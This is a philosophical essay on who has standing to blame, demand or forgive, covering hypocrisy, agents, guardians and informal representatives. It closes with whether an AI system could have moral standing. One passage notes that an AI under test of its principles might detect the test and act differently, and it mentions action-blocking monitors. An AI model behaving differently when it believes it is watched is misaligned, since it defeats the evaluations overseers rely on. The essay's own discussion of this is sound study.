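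Fritz and Miller keep Wallace's idea about equality but look for the fault in the hypocrite's dispositions. Having done the same thing is not enough to make someone a hypocrite, because Jeff could blame Kate if he blamed himself just as much. Nor must people remember all their faults. Laura once made a rude remark to a colleague and has forgotten it, but she has since become considerate and would blame herself if anyone reminded her. A hypocrite is someone who has broken a rule and is disposed to blame other people for breaking it but not herself, without any good reason for the difference. Fritz and Miller then argue as follows:

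1. Someone with this disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality where that rule is concerned.
2. Impartiality follows from the equality of persons, so she rejects their equality too.
3. But their equality is what gives her the right to blame others for breaking the rule.
4. A person who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.
5. So she has no right to blame others for breaking that rule.

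The fourth step is the doubtful one. Fritz and Miller say that the equality of persons also gives each of us a right not to suffer unjust harm. Someone who thinks he is better than everyone else does not forfeit *that* right, so they need to explain why the right to blame is easier to lose.

Todd objects that the argument would silence too many people. He imagines that he always answers emails promptly and scolds Ellie for her late replies, but never scolds Suilin, who is just as bad. He has no good reason for treating them differently, and Fritz and Miller accept that, by their reasoning, he has no standing to blame either of them. Todd thinks Ellie should instead complain that he is using his standing unfairly. He also imagines terrorists who have attacked Paris telling Westerners that they may not condemn the attack, because they hardly noticed a similar one in Turkey. The terrorists might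 be right about Western prejudice, but it seems absurd that this would deprive their critics of the right to blame them. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the equality account against this and other recent challenges.

### Commitment to the value

Todd himself argues that hypocrites lack standing because they aren't committed to the values they invoke. He thinks being committed to a value requires endorsing it and being at least somewhat motivated to act on it. He tests this on three shopkeepers who are furious about shoplifting in their own shops. Simon steals from other shops. Sebastian has set out to steal several times, but each time his car broke down or the shop was shut. Samuel has no car and no suitable shop within walking distance, and regrets that he can't steal. It would be odd if Sebastian and Samuel had better standing than Simon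 just because circumstances stopped them from stealing.

Todd explains complicity in the same way. An ordinary Nazi commander, Steffen, orders a guard to raise the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Jonas, another commander, gives the same order, but he secretly opposes the regime and has picked the guard he thinks most likely to let the prisoners go. In each case the guard raises the alarm and the prisoners die. Jonas can blame his guard and Steffen can't, although both gave the order. Todd concludes that involvement removes standing only when it shows that the critic doesn't really care.

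The account also allows people to regain standing. Todd considers Paul, who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world but later returned and became a devoted father. At 45, Paul is indignant with a young man who has abandoned his own family in the same way. Todd thinks Paul may blame him, but Paul can't honestly say he doesn't understand how anyone could do such a thing.

The main difficulty is deciding how committed a critic has to be. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a version of Todd's view in his book *The Beam and the Mote* (2023). In their review, *A Deeper Understanding of Moral Standing*, Fritz and Miller point out that most hypocrites believe in the rules they invoke and have some motivation to follow them. An unfaithful husband who berates his wife's lover may sincerely disapprove of affairs, and may have resisted one or two. He seems to be committed to fidelity on Todd's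 undemanding definition of commitment. Lippert-Rasmussen requires strong motivation but says little about how strong.

Neither Todd nor Lippert-Rasmussen can explain why a lack of commitment should make anyone lose their standing. Todd suggests that it may just be a basic moral fact. Lippert-Rasmussen uses equality to explain something different, why hypocritical blame is wrong when it is. A hypocrite demands an answer from someone who could just as reasonably demand one from her, and she ignores this. That seems a better use of equality than Fritz and Miller's, because it explains Kate's grievance against Jeff without requiring that Jeff forfeit a right.

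### What the wrongdoer may ignore

Herstein asks how Kate may respond to Jeff's criticism once she has pointed out his hypocrisy. His main example is the Turkish president Recep Erdogan, who condemned the Syrian dictator Bashar Assad for using chemical weapons and demanded that he stop, although people suspected Erdogan's own army of using them too. Assad could disregard the fact that *Erdogan* demanded it. But he already had overwhelming reasons to stop, and Erdogan's hypocrisy didn't weaken them.

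Herstein calls the reason that Assad could disregard a directive-reason, meaning a reason to do something because someone has asked for it or demanded it. Criticism often contains other reasons. When Jeff tells Kate that she cheated honest candidates out of a place, he also points to a fact about those candidates. Herstein complains that people abuse the charge of hypocrisy when they use it to dismiss such facts along with the demand.

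Herstein argues that a hypocrite's demand can still give a directive-reason. Suppose two parents who smoke plead with their adult daughter not to start. She could reply that they are in no position to ask, but she could also, without being irrational, overlook their hypocrisy and not smoke *because* they asked her. A sceptic might say that she would really be trying to spare them distress, so Herstein gives her a twin sister who knows exactly how their parents feel but has not heard the plea. If the first daughter rightly feels bound in a way that her twin does not, the plea itself must have given her some reason.

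The daughter doesn't have to weigh her parents' hypocrisy against their plea, either. Herstein compares the parents to a friend who never gives anyone a lift but now wants one to the airport. Normally a close friend's request would count for more than an acquaintance's, but here both would get the same reply, and nobody would need to work out how strong the request was before replying.

Herstein's explanation adapts Raz's idea of reasons that pre-empt others. A man's promise to meet a friend at the pub *requires* him to exclude a later, better dinner invitation from his deliberations. A critic's hypocrisy, meddling or lack of status only *permits* the person criticized to exclude the demand, however weighty it is. The daughter may therefore listen to her parents if she likes. Sometimes she should, and Herstein is tempted to tell her that she must not ignore them even though she is permitted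 to.

Herstein's opponent could say that the plea has no force until the daughter decides to overlook the hypocrisy. Herstein replies that people often overlook hypocrisy because of who is asking, which suggests that the request already mattered to them. This is convincing for parents and close friends but less so for Erdogan, since it is hard to see why Assad would do anything just because Erdogan asked.

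If Herstein is right, someone can have the authority to make a demand but lack the standing to press it. This makes sense of Stephanie's position after her day at the beach. The promiser may refuse to listen to her lecture him about keeping promises, but he still owed her his help. She could also have released him that morning, because a person who breaks a promise can still release other people from their promises to her.

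### Bell's doubts about standing

The philosopher Macalester Bell thinks that standing has no place in the ethics of blame. In a 2013 article, she rejects the usual conditions that a critic must not be hypocritical, complicit or meddling. She also rejects the condition that the critic and the wrongdoer must be contemporaries, which would prevent anyone alive today from blaming a slave owner of 1780. As Fritz and Miller report, Bell accepts that hypocrisy is a moral fault. But she argues that people can also be mean, petty, stingy or arrogant when they blame someone, and nobody thinks that petty people lack standing.

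A hypocrite's blame may also do some good. Suppose a manager who bullies his own staff is the only person to see a colleague bullying a trainee. If he blames the colleague, the colleague may stop. If he keeps quiet because he is a hypocrite, the trainee is no better off. Upadhyaya, in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, treats this as a dilemma, since hypocritical blame seems wrong yet better than silence.

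Fritz and Miller reply to Bell that only the hypocrite rejects the equality on which the right to blame depends. But an arrogant person surely rejects it too, and more openly than most hypocrites. If an arrogant person keeps the standing to blame, as Fritz and Miller believe, it is hard to see why a hypocrite would lose it.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of standing provides a better reply. On his account, a person with standing is free to blame the wrongdoer and has the authority to put the wrongdoer under a duty to respond, for instance by apologising. A petty critic can have this authority, but the bullying manager lacks it because his colleague could demand the same of him. So Bell can be right that the manager should speak up, and the colleague can be right that he owes the manager no apology.

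The definition works best for blame addressed to the wrongdoer. Lippert-Rasmussen extends it to blame that people express to others, but Fritz and Miller object that a woman who criticises a colleague to her husband does not give him a duty to join in. They also dispute one of Lippert-Rasmussen's further conditions, which few people have good enough memories to meet, because a critic can lack standing if she has innocently forgotten that she once committed a similar wrong.

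Matt King, another sceptic, argues that the usual conditions can't all be conditions on the same thing. A hypocrite seems to lose a standing that everyone starts with, whereas an outsider to a marriage never had standing to criticise the couple and would have to acquire it. Todd can reply with his view that the outsider lacks only a standing to speak, which depends on how close the outsider is to the couple.

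Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, argues that hypocrisy, complicity and meddling matter mainly as signs that the blame itself may be inaccurate or out of proportion. On this view, challenging a critic's standing is a way to start a conversation about what the accused really did. This fits the outsider to the marriage, who may well have misunderstood what he saw, but not Jeff, who knows what Kate did. Reis-Dennis (2025), in *Blame's Topography*, argues that philosophers have relied on too simple a psychology, discussing blame in general and neglecting the variety of blaming emotions. Keegan's case supports him. Most people wouldn't mind if Keegan were saddened by how Ian treats Ira, but they might well object if he were outraged.

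### What such an objection can still do

Suppose Stephanie's neighbour, who has let down many friends, tells the promiser that she hurt her back lifting the wardrobe alone and that he should be ashamed. The promiser can refuse to take this criticism from the neighbour, but Stephanie's injury is still a reason to ring her.

The promiser may wonder whether to believe the neighbour. Todd compares a recently reformed wrongdoer to a film critic who once praised a dreadful film and whose recommendations people will distrust for a while. This kind of doubt concerns epistemic authority, and evidence can remove it. If the neighbour has a photograph of Stephanie on the floor beside the wardrobe, the promiser has to believe him. But the photograph would not restore the neighbour's standing, because the promiser never challenged him on the facts.

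The promiser still owes the neighbour no explanation, though he may choose to give one, just as the smokers' daughter may choose to listen. An AI system would have no broken promises of its own for him to point to, but that alone would hardly show that he had to answer to it. If Stephanie's sister overhears the conversation and repeats the neighbour's criticism word for word, the promiser will need a different reply.

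## How one party can make a claim for another

The promiser's reply should depend on what the sister is doing. If Stephanie asked the sister to pass on a complaint, the complaint is Stephanie's, and he can't dismiss it by pointing out that the sister breaks promises too. If Stephanie only grumbled in private and the sister repeats it, he learns that Stephanie is angry, but Stephanie has not complained to him. If the sister is speaking for herself, she has the same kind of standing as any other bystander, and her own record of keeping promises matters.

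These differences matter more when the victim badly needs help. Suppose a landlord cuts off a tenant's heating in January because he wants her to leave. She may be too ill or frightened to deal with him herself. A friend could carry her words to him, or an agent could negotiate for her. If she could not make decisions at all, a guardian could act in her place. Somebody might appoint himself her spokesman, or a neighbour might object in his own name. The neighbour would not be a proxy, because a proxy makes a claim in another person's name, with or without that person's authorisation.

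### Messengers and agents

Suppose a tenant gives a friend a note telling her landlord to turn the heating on tonight. The friend doesn't need any authority over the landlord, and doesn't need to agree with the note or even understand it. A letter could convey the demand just as well, and so could an AI system that passed on her words. The landlord can't answer the demand by saying that the friend is behind with his own rent, because the tenant is the one making it.

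A tenant who asks her landlord for heat through a friend can correct the message by sending a new one. If the friend mistakenly says there is no hurry, the landlord still owes her heat that night because she never gave him more time, though he may have an excuse for waiting until morning. The friend is accountable to her for the mistake. If the landlord doubts that the message came from her, he can call her to check.

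An agent makes decisions for the person he represents. The tenant might ask her brother to get the heating back and settle everything else as he thinks best. If he allows the landlord two days in return for £100 off the rent, the landlord may take the two days, even if the tenant would have held out for more. The brother's authority comes from her and extends only as far as she chose. She can dismiss him later, but she can't normally undo what he has already agreed, so if she dislikes the bargain, she should complain to him.

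The same reasoning applies if Stephanie leaves her sister to deal with the promiser and is then furious that her sister let him off. If Stephanie left the decision to her sister, he is free to stay in the café. If she said that her sister could change the time but not cancel, her sister had no power to release him. The case is harder if Stephanie told him that her sister would decide everything, but told only her sister about the limit. He couldn't have known about it, so it seems fair to treat him as released. Under what lawyers call apparent authority, someone who leads others to believe that an agent acts for her may have to accept what the agent does.

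The brother controls what the landlord has to do, but the landlord does not owe *him* any heating. Jonker gives a similar example in *Contractualist Justification and the Direction of a Duty*. He promises Stephanie, who is putting on a magic show, that he will dance like a chicken whenever a randomly chosen audience member insists. The audience member can then demand the dance or let him off, but it would be odd to say that Jonker owes it to the audience member, who may not even enjoy it.

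### Control and interests

Jonker's dance is a problem for the will theory of rights, which holds that a person has a right when she controls someone else's duty. *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (Sreenivasan 2005) takes its account of control from Hart, who divided it into three powers: to waive the duty, to choose whether to enforce it if the other person breaks it, and to waive the compensation he then owes. A will theorist could say that Stephanie still has the deeper control because she can cancel the whole arrangement with Jonker, just as the tenant can dismiss her brother.

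But suppose the tenant falls into a coma. She can no longer waive or enforce her claims, or dismiss whoever does so for her. Sreenivasan points out that, on the will theory, a person in a coma would have no right against people who assaulted her or stole from her. If a court gave her powers to a guardian, the theory would count the guardian as the right holder. A landlord who stole the tenant's jewellery would then wrong her guardian rather than her.

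The main rival is the interest theory, roughly the view that we owe a duty to the person it is meant to benefit. On this view, we can owe duties to people in comas. Kurki, in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, adds that every Western legal system requires compensation when someone wrongfully injures a child or a mentally disabled person, and that the interest theory explains this simply.

The problem for the interest theory is that too many people benefit. Suppose you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100, and she means to spend it on her child. The child would benefit, but you surely don't owe the child anything. Matthew Kramer, who defends the interest theory, asks whose loss would be enough to show that you had broken your duty. Your sister's not getting the £100 would show it, but the child's not getting a present would not, since your sister might have changed her mind.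 Sreenivasan replies that your grandmother, who likes to see her grandchildren do well, also loses something if you don't pay. He can't see how Kramer could exclude her without also excluding your brother, to whom you made the promise.

Sreenivasan therefore combines the theories. On his view, a duty is owed to someone if she was given or denied the power to waive it in order to serve her interests on balance. A healthy tenant is usually better off deciding for herself whether to waive a duty, while one in a coma is better off if a guardian decides. The guardian does not become the right holder, because he has the power for her sake. Sreenivasan applies the same test to public prosecutors. If they control criminal charges mainly to keep the administration of justice consistent, they are not acting as the victims' trustees, and the duties they enforce do not correspond to individual rights.

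Jonker thinks this still starts in the wrong place, because we can't know whose interests should decide who gets the power unless we already know to whom the landlord owes the duty. He takes this objection from Simon Căbulea May, whose survey *Directed Duties* (2015) asks what makes a duty owed to one party rather than another. May calls this the direction problem and compares theories that answer it by who controls the duty, who may demand that it be met, or whose interests are at stake.

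Jonker treats the will and interest theories as compatible. The tenant's interests explain why the landlord owes her heat, and powers such as waiving the duty normally follow from his owing it to her. The interests that count are those it would be reasonable for someone in her position to care about. A tenant who likes a cold flat still has such an interest, while her sister does not acquire a right to the heating by worrying about her. This division also helps explain guardianship, because a guardian can hold the powers while the landlord still owes the heat to the tenant.

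An earlier paper of May's, *Moral Status and the Direction of Duties* (2012), helps with those who can never claim anything. Delon (2023), in *Relational nonhuman personhood*, quotes the four conditions May sets for the kind of moral status involved:

- The being has interests that somebody can further.
- Somebody has a moral reason to further those interests as such.
- That reason does not treat the being's interests as a means to something else.
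- The reason comes from the moral value of the being itself.

May writes that the direction of a duty matters because "it ties duties to individuals' moral status". That tie is missing in Feinberg's Nowheresville, where motorists stop at red lights, but not for one another's sake.

An infant meets May's conditions, and so does a cat, although neither can complain on its own behalf. It is less clear whether the dead meet them, since they may not have interests that anyone can still further. The conditions also leave open what a being is owed. For example, I may have a reason to help a lost stranger for her own sake without owing her an hour of my time. So May's account explains why we can wrong those who cannot complain, but we still need something like Jonker's comparison of interests to work out when we do.

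### Whose authority a guardian uses

The tenant in a coma did not appoint her guardian. His authority comes from a court or a statute, and a parent's comes from law and custom. The tenant cannot correct him while she is unconscious, so someone else must be able to. In practice, a relative or a social worker can usually ask a court to replace him. He answers for his mistakes to the court and also to the tenant, who can call him to account if she wakes up.

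Darwall describes individual authority as discretionary, but a guardian has much less discretion than the tenant had, so he isn't simply using her authority until she can use it again. She could have let the landlord off because she felt sorry for him, or because she couldn't be bothered to argue. Her guardian may give up her compensation only for a reason that concerns her, and his own pity for the landlord isn't one.

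As well as protecting the tenant's interests, the guardian has authority over her claim, though he holds that authority in trust for her. When he accepts £500 from the landlord for the damage, he settles the claim, and she will not normally be able to demand the money again when she recovers. A neighbour who brings an electric heater to the flat may protect her interests better than the guardian does, but can't settle her claim.

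A will theorist could insist that the powers still belong to the tenant and that the guardian merely exercises them for her. That is believable if she left instructions. Suppose she had written that nobody was to sue the landlord, who is an old friend. A guardian who follows her wishes, even if a lawsuit would make her richer, is close to being a messenger. But an infant has never had a will of this sort to follow. The natural explanation for why the powers belong to the infant and not to his parents is that the parents must use them for his good, which is what an interest theorist would say.

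### Spokespeople nobody appointed

Suppose the landlord has cut off the whole building's heating, and one tenant goes to a council meeting to complain about her own flat. The councillors ask her what the tenants want and record her answers in the minutes as the tenants' view. Salkin (2024) describes a very similar case in *Speaking for Others* and says the councillors have made this woman a representative.

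Salkin, a political philosopher at Stanford, calls people informal political representatives when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group on a matter of public concern, although nobody elected or selected them by any regular procedure. Martin Luther King and Greta Thunberg are examples. An audience can confer the role by attributing a person's statements to the group, relying on her to find out what its members want, or inviting her to stand in for them. None of this requires the group's permission, or hers. Salkin calls her conscripted if she doesn't know that people treat her as a representative or doesn't want them to.

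Each audience confers the role only for itself and in a given context, so the landlord may not regard the councillors' spokeswoman as speaking for the tenants. She gains the power to influence what the councillors believe about the tenants, which can matter a great deal, but not authority over the tenants' claims. On Salkin's account, a representative can make concessions for a group only if the group has authorised her. Without authorisation, the woman at the meeting can report that the flats are freezing, but she can't accept £50 a head to settle the matter. Authorisation also gives a representative more discretion about how to represent the group's members, and she may sometimes criticise them if they don't honour a commitment she has made for them.

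The difference can have serious consequences. In 1895, the black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience of black and white southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and pledged them the patient help of his race. If black Americans had not authorised him to make concessions, on Salkin's account he had conceded nothing on their behalf. But white listeners who believed he had made concessions for them could still act as if the matter were settled. W. E. B. Du Bois, Washington's best-known critic, objected to this, among other things.

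Speaking for other people can harm them even when everything said is accurate. Linda Alcoff, an American philosopher, opens her classic essay on speaking for others with the example of Anne Cameron, a Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over", saying that her books were disempowering for Native authors. As Alcoff tells it, Cameron agreed. The writers' objection would have held even if her books had been entirely accurate, because she was taking up a place they could have filled.

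Alcoff's other case, about power, is President Bush's response when Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's elections in 1989. Bush declared that the Panamanian people had spoken and wanted Noriega out, then planned an invasion. He may well have been right about how people voted, but voting against Noriega did not amount to asking for American troops. Still, his audience might have heard him report what the Panamanians had said and concluded that he was acting on their instructions.

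Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and by what criteria. Some feminists had concluded that even speaking for other women was arrogant and illegitimate. But if nobody spoke for anyone else, some people would not be heard. Salkin mentions registered sex offenders in the United States, whom residency rules can leave with nowhere to live. Few elected politicians will take up their case, so unelected advocates do. Even people who dislike sex offenders can think that somebody should explain the problem to a legislature.

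Salkin therefore accepts unauthorised representation, but with conditions. Writing mainly about oppressed and marginalised groups, she says a representative has two kinds of duty. "Democracy within" duties require the representative to consult the people she represents, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. "Justice without" duties require her to use her influence against the oppression or marginalisation they face. The two kinds can conflict. If the council calls an emergency hearing for this afternoon, a representative who insists on consulting every tenant first may miss it.

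The audience also has duties. Salkin says that it may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has good reason to think she knows enough, has concluded that she is willing and that the group has authorised her or would do so, and has overcome any presumption against treating her as a representative. The councillors may therefore listen to someone whom the tenants have had no chance to choose, if they conclude that the tenants would authorise her, but that conclusion doesn't allow her to bind the tenants.

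Someone who speaks for tenants need not be a tenant herself. Salkin thinks there can be good reason to let an outsider speak for a group, for example if its members are shut out of the meeting, if the councillors would not believe them, or if some might be in the country illegally and risk deportation by coming forward. But Salkin is stricter where a group's oppressors claimed that its members were incapable of governing themselves. Even an expert outsider should then normally defer to the group. The only exception is an outsider whom the group has authorised and who stays in active conversation with its members.

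A bad spokesperson is hard to get rid of if she was never elected because, as Salkin remarks, she can't be impeached. If the woman at the meeting wrongly tells the councillors that the tenants would be happy with extra blankets, the tenants can complain to her, but she holds no post they can remove her from. They have to persuade the councillors to stop treating her as the tenants' representative, perhaps by sending someone else to contradict her. She answers to the tenants for misdescribing what they want, and the councillors share the blame if they never asked whether she had spoken to any of them.

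### Objecting in one's own name

A neighbour doesn't need the tenant's permission to tell the landlord that he has behaved disgracefully. Her representative authority did not come from the tenant, so the tenant cannot take it away. The tenant may fear eviction and ask her to keep quiet. That would be a strong reason to stop writing letters, but she would still have the authority to blame the landlord. Since she speaks for herself, she answers for her own mistakes, and the landlord may also point out that she once did the same thing to a lodger.

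Other people may take the neighbour for the tenant's representative anyway. If newspapers start reporting her opinions as the tenant's, she has become a spokesperson without meaning to. Salkin thinks a conscripted representative with a lot of influence must sometimes try to do the job properly and sometimes disavow it, unless that would be too much to ask of her. Here the neighbour could simply tell the reporters to ring the tenant.

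### The tenant's heating

The table below shows what each party can do once the landlord has turned the heating off. The guardian's column covers the case where the tenant cannot make decisions.

| Act | Tenant | Neighbour | Authorised agent | Guardian | Self-appointed spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame | Yes | In her own name | In his own name | In his own name | In his own name |
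| Demand repair | Yes, as her due | As a member of the moral community | Yes, for the tenant | Yes, for the tenant | As a member of the moral community |
| Waive | Usually | No | If she authorised it | Only for her sake | No |
| Accept an apology | Yes | No | As part of a settlement | As part of a settlement | No |
| Forgive | Yes | Not for the tenant | Not for the tenant | Not for the tenant | Not for the tenant |

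Anyone can report the wrong, because a report only has to be true. Blame is an attitude, so nobody can hold it on someone else's behalf. The tenant's brother can tell the landlord that she blames him, but if the brother thinks the landlord did nothing wrong, he is only delivering a message.

If a tenant's neighbour can hold the landlord to a moral standard, she can demand that he repair the heating, though some people would say she can't because she isn't the one who is cold. But she can't decide for the tenant whether to take a lower rent instead of a new boiler, or whether a repair on Thursday is soon enough. Calling himself the tenant's spokesman doesn't give a man the power to make these decisions either.

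The tenant can usually waive the repair, but in many places she can't sign away her right to a habitable home. Sreenivasan observes that people commonly see such a restriction as strengthening a right. A landlord has less to gain from bullying a tenant into signing a waiver that would have no legal force. The tenant's guardian might waive a small claim to spare her a long dispute, but he could not waive it as a favour to the landlord.

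Apologies are more difficult. The landlord has to address his apology to the tenant, even if he sends the letter through her brother. The brother can agree that a written apology and £200 will close the dispute, and she can't then reopen it because she finds the letter insincere. A guardian can do the same for a tenant in a coma. In that sense, both can accept an apology. But their acceptance doesn't make it true that the tenant found the apology good enough, and she may still think it a poor one when she reads it.

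Forgiveness has caused the most argument. Scarre, in *Who Is Entitled to Forgive?*, distinguishes forgiving on the victim's behalf, which he thinks is always illegitimate, from forgiving in one's own name, which he thinks is sometimes appropriate. Pettigrove (2009) also argues that people other than the victim can forgive. MacLachlan, in *Forgiveness and Moral Solidarity*, holds that the right to forgive extends beyond victims, though not to everyone. She thinks that restricting it to victims overlooks the bystanders and others who stand in solidarity with them. On one version of the idea, a third party forgives by giving up indignation, whereas the victim gives up resentment. If the neighbour had been furious with the landlord for months, she could forgive him in this way, and the tenant would be free to go on resenting him.

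A defender of proxy forgiveness could reply to Scarre that someone with proper authority to represent a victim can forgive for her, much as the tenant's brother can settle her claim. But a settlement changes what the landlord owes, and the tenant can authorise that in advance. She can't authorise her brother to overcome her resentment on her behalf. She could tell him to say "she forgives you" if the landlord seemed sorry, but she might still hate the landlord when her brother says it. Once she has forgiven the landlord, anyone can tell him so for her.

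## Whether an AI could have standing of its own

The tenant's neighbour can blame the landlord without anyone's permission because she belongs to the moral community. Suppose an AI system runs the building's boiler. The landlord tells it to cut off the heating to the tenant's flat in January, and it does. An hour later it sends him a message saying that he is wronging the tenant and must turn the heating back on. The tenant has not asked for its help and doesn't know about the message. The message is correct, and the landlord already has to answer to the tenant. Does he also have to answer to the system?

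On Darwall's account, standing requires second-personal competence, and an AI system is not excluded just because it isn't human. The system would have to recognise a legitimate demand, act on it because it is legitimate, and hold itself accountable. If it makes demands of its own, it should also be answerable for them.

### Recognising a legitimate demand

A thermostat responds the same way whether a tenant or a burglar turns the dial. To respond to the tenant's claim, the boiler system would need to recognize that she is entitled to ask for heat, and that the landlord may lower the temperature overnight but may not make her home too cold to live in.

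Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) write in *Artificial Persons* that leading AI models can pick out what matters morally in an unfamiliar case, and that the models' verdicts vary less with the wording than those of typical human subjects. They argue that an AI system could be a person even if it had no conscious experience, though they do not think that any existing system is one.

Their standard comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted a definition of a person that citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. For questions of justice, Rawls counted someone as a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, which lets her understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what would make her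 life worthwhile.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether anything in these powers requires consciousness. Rawls expected ordinary citizens to understand the principles of justice, so understanding them cannot take much more than knowing what they require and roughly why. An artist's conception of the good may be to devote herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy. An AI might similarly devote itself to scientific research and want money to buy computing power.

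Someone could object that an unconscious system only imitates understanding. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call the supposedly genuine kind "champagne understanding" and ask what it would add to the supposed imitation. They imagine AI systems that have kept to fair terms and helped to produce a society's wealth, but are refused any share by humans because they are not conscious. The systems can follow the argument as well as anyone, yet nobody could justify the refusal to them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also imagine making one of these systems as sentient as a shrimp and changing nothing else. If persons had to be sentient, that change alone would raise it from the moral status of a chair to full citizenship.

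The shrimp example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any sentience would be enough. The argument about wealth depends more on what the reader already believes. A tractor also helps to produce wealth, but nobody owes it a share, because it has no ends that a share would serve. A reader who doubts that anything can be good *for* an unconscious system will think the same is true of that system.

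But Darwall's moral community depends mainly on the first power. A system could want nothing for itself and still recognise that the tenant is entitled to heat.

### Acting on the demand because it is legitimate

Rawls required citizens to act from the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. He worried about people who treat cooperation as a truce and will break it once they are strong enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that the robustness of a commitment is what matters. A system has the right kind of commitment if it would keep to fair terms in any circumstances, including when it could gain by breaking them.

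Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that researchers could test an AI's commitment to a principle more thoroughly than a person's. For example, researchers could run a system through simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and check whether it respects the other side's rights each time. They could also look inside the model to see whether the principle influences its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a sophisticated system might notice the test and behave differently, but they add, following Kant, that people can't be certain of their own motives either.

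Robust behaviour is still not enough. One suggested mechanism is a monitor that blocks any unacceptable action before the system can carry it out. The boiler system would then never freeze a tenant, however the landlord phrased his order. But a speed limiter also keeps a lorry within the limit, whether or not the limit is legitimate. Evidence from inside the model would be more convincing. Suppose the system stopped heating a flat when it detected that the request was forged, and started again when the real tenant wrote. If researchers could trace both decisions to its judgement of who was entitled to ask, it would be reasonable to say that the system acted on her claim.

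### Holding itself accountable

Darwall describes a man who has an absolute rule against stepping on people's feet. The man would pass any test of robustness, but he isn't accountable to anyone for keeping the rule. An AI system could be just as principled and unaccountable. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar partly address this problem by saying that a sense of justice includes recognizing that one owes other people a justification.

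*Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, by Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, works out in more detail what accountability would require of something that isn't human, in this case a corporation. In April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, suffered serious injuries when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him, which made the public angrier. People seemed to think the airline itself owed him a proper answer.

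Morrison and colleagues draw three conditions from Darwall's work:

- Attitude: other people can form reactive attitudes, such as resentment, towards the corporation.
- Address: by expressing those attitudes, they can start a dialogue with it.
- Authority: it can recognise other people as sources of moral reasons, give those reasons weight when it deliberates, and respond appropriately.

A hurricane fails the second condition because nobody can start a dialogue with it. According to Morrison and colleagues, psychopaths meet the first two conditions but fail the third because they do not acknowledge anyone else's moral authority.

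Morrison and colleagues don't claim that any actual corporation meets all three conditions. One obstacle is that corporations have no feelings. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that angry blame calls for remorse, that remorse has to hurt, and that without the hurt a victim could never be sure that an apology was sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that we can't be sure that a person's apology is sincere either, and have to rely on credible signals.

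They also argue that people can address a corporation only through a forum connected to how it makes decisions. This condition is useful for judging AI systems. A chatbot may apologise fluently to a user who says it has insulted her, but if it then insults the next user in the same way, her complaint has not affected how it makes decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar likewise think that a bare language model is not a candidate for personhood, because a person needs memory and commitments that last.

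In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List observes that corporations and AI systems can both have goals, form something like beliefs and act on them. He tentatively concludes that both might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. But when an airline grasps that it has wronged a passenger, an employee has read the passenger's letter and understood it, and that employee already belongs to the moral community. An AI system would have to do the understanding itself, so a convincing case that corporations are moral agents would not settle whether AI systems are.

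Another difference between the two cases is that Morrison and colleagues don't need the corporation to have feelings, because they locate the feeling in the person who blames it. That helps to explain how an unfeeling thing could be blamed, but not how it could blame anyone else. Darwall's representative authority is an entitlement to an attitude, and a system without feelings may not have such an attitude. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention one way round this, the Stoic view that an emotion is assent to a judgement about what is good or bad. On that view, the boiler system could be indignant without feeling anything, but indignation in Strawson's sense seems to involve more than assent to a judgement.

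### Answering for the demands it makes

The computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio thinks that more capable models would be no closer to having standing (*Asymmetric Communication*, 2026). He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game in which speakers keep score of what each is committed and entitled to. When the neighbour tells the landlord that the tenant has had no heat since Monday, she commits herself to the truth of that claim. The landlord can ask how she knows. If she made it up, he can demand an apology, and people will be slower to believe her next time.

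On Fenoglio's view, a language model is not a player in this game, although its output enters it. Only the human receiver decides whether the output is correct, only humans are accountable for it, and it has significance only if humans take it up. He accepts that some models can describe habits that researchers have trained into them, but he denies that an accurate self-report is a commitment. To be committed, a speaker must be in a position where other people can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements, and where she bears the consequences. Behavioural tests cannot show that a system is in that position.

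Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in that position. His argument rules out only the inference that a system has standing because it has certain abilities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would agree with him that current systems lack standing, but they would try to change this by redesigning the systems, while Fenoglio thinks people would have to change the practices around them.

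Fenoglio's account has trouble with unjust practices. The planters of Jamaica did not treat the people they enslaved as entitled to challenge them, but those people were entitled to. Fenoglio could answer that they held one another to account and were therefore already players. That is true, but it suggests that their entitlement depended on their ability to play, and that the planters were wrong to ignore it. If so, a society could also be wrong to deny standing to an AI system that had this ability. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar warn against an easy analogy between AI and excluded people, but they want a test of personhood that those on the outside could show they had passed.

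Fenoglio is more persuasive about consequences. Suppose the boiler system accused the landlord wrongly, because the tenant had gone abroad and asked for the heating to be off. A neighbour who had made the same accusation would have to face the landlord afterwards, but the system would carry on as before. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) quotes List's suggestion that assets or insurance should back an AI's responsibility, to cover fines and compensation. The money might help the landlord, but it would not make the system answerable, just as parents who pay for a window their toddler broke do not make the toddler answerable.

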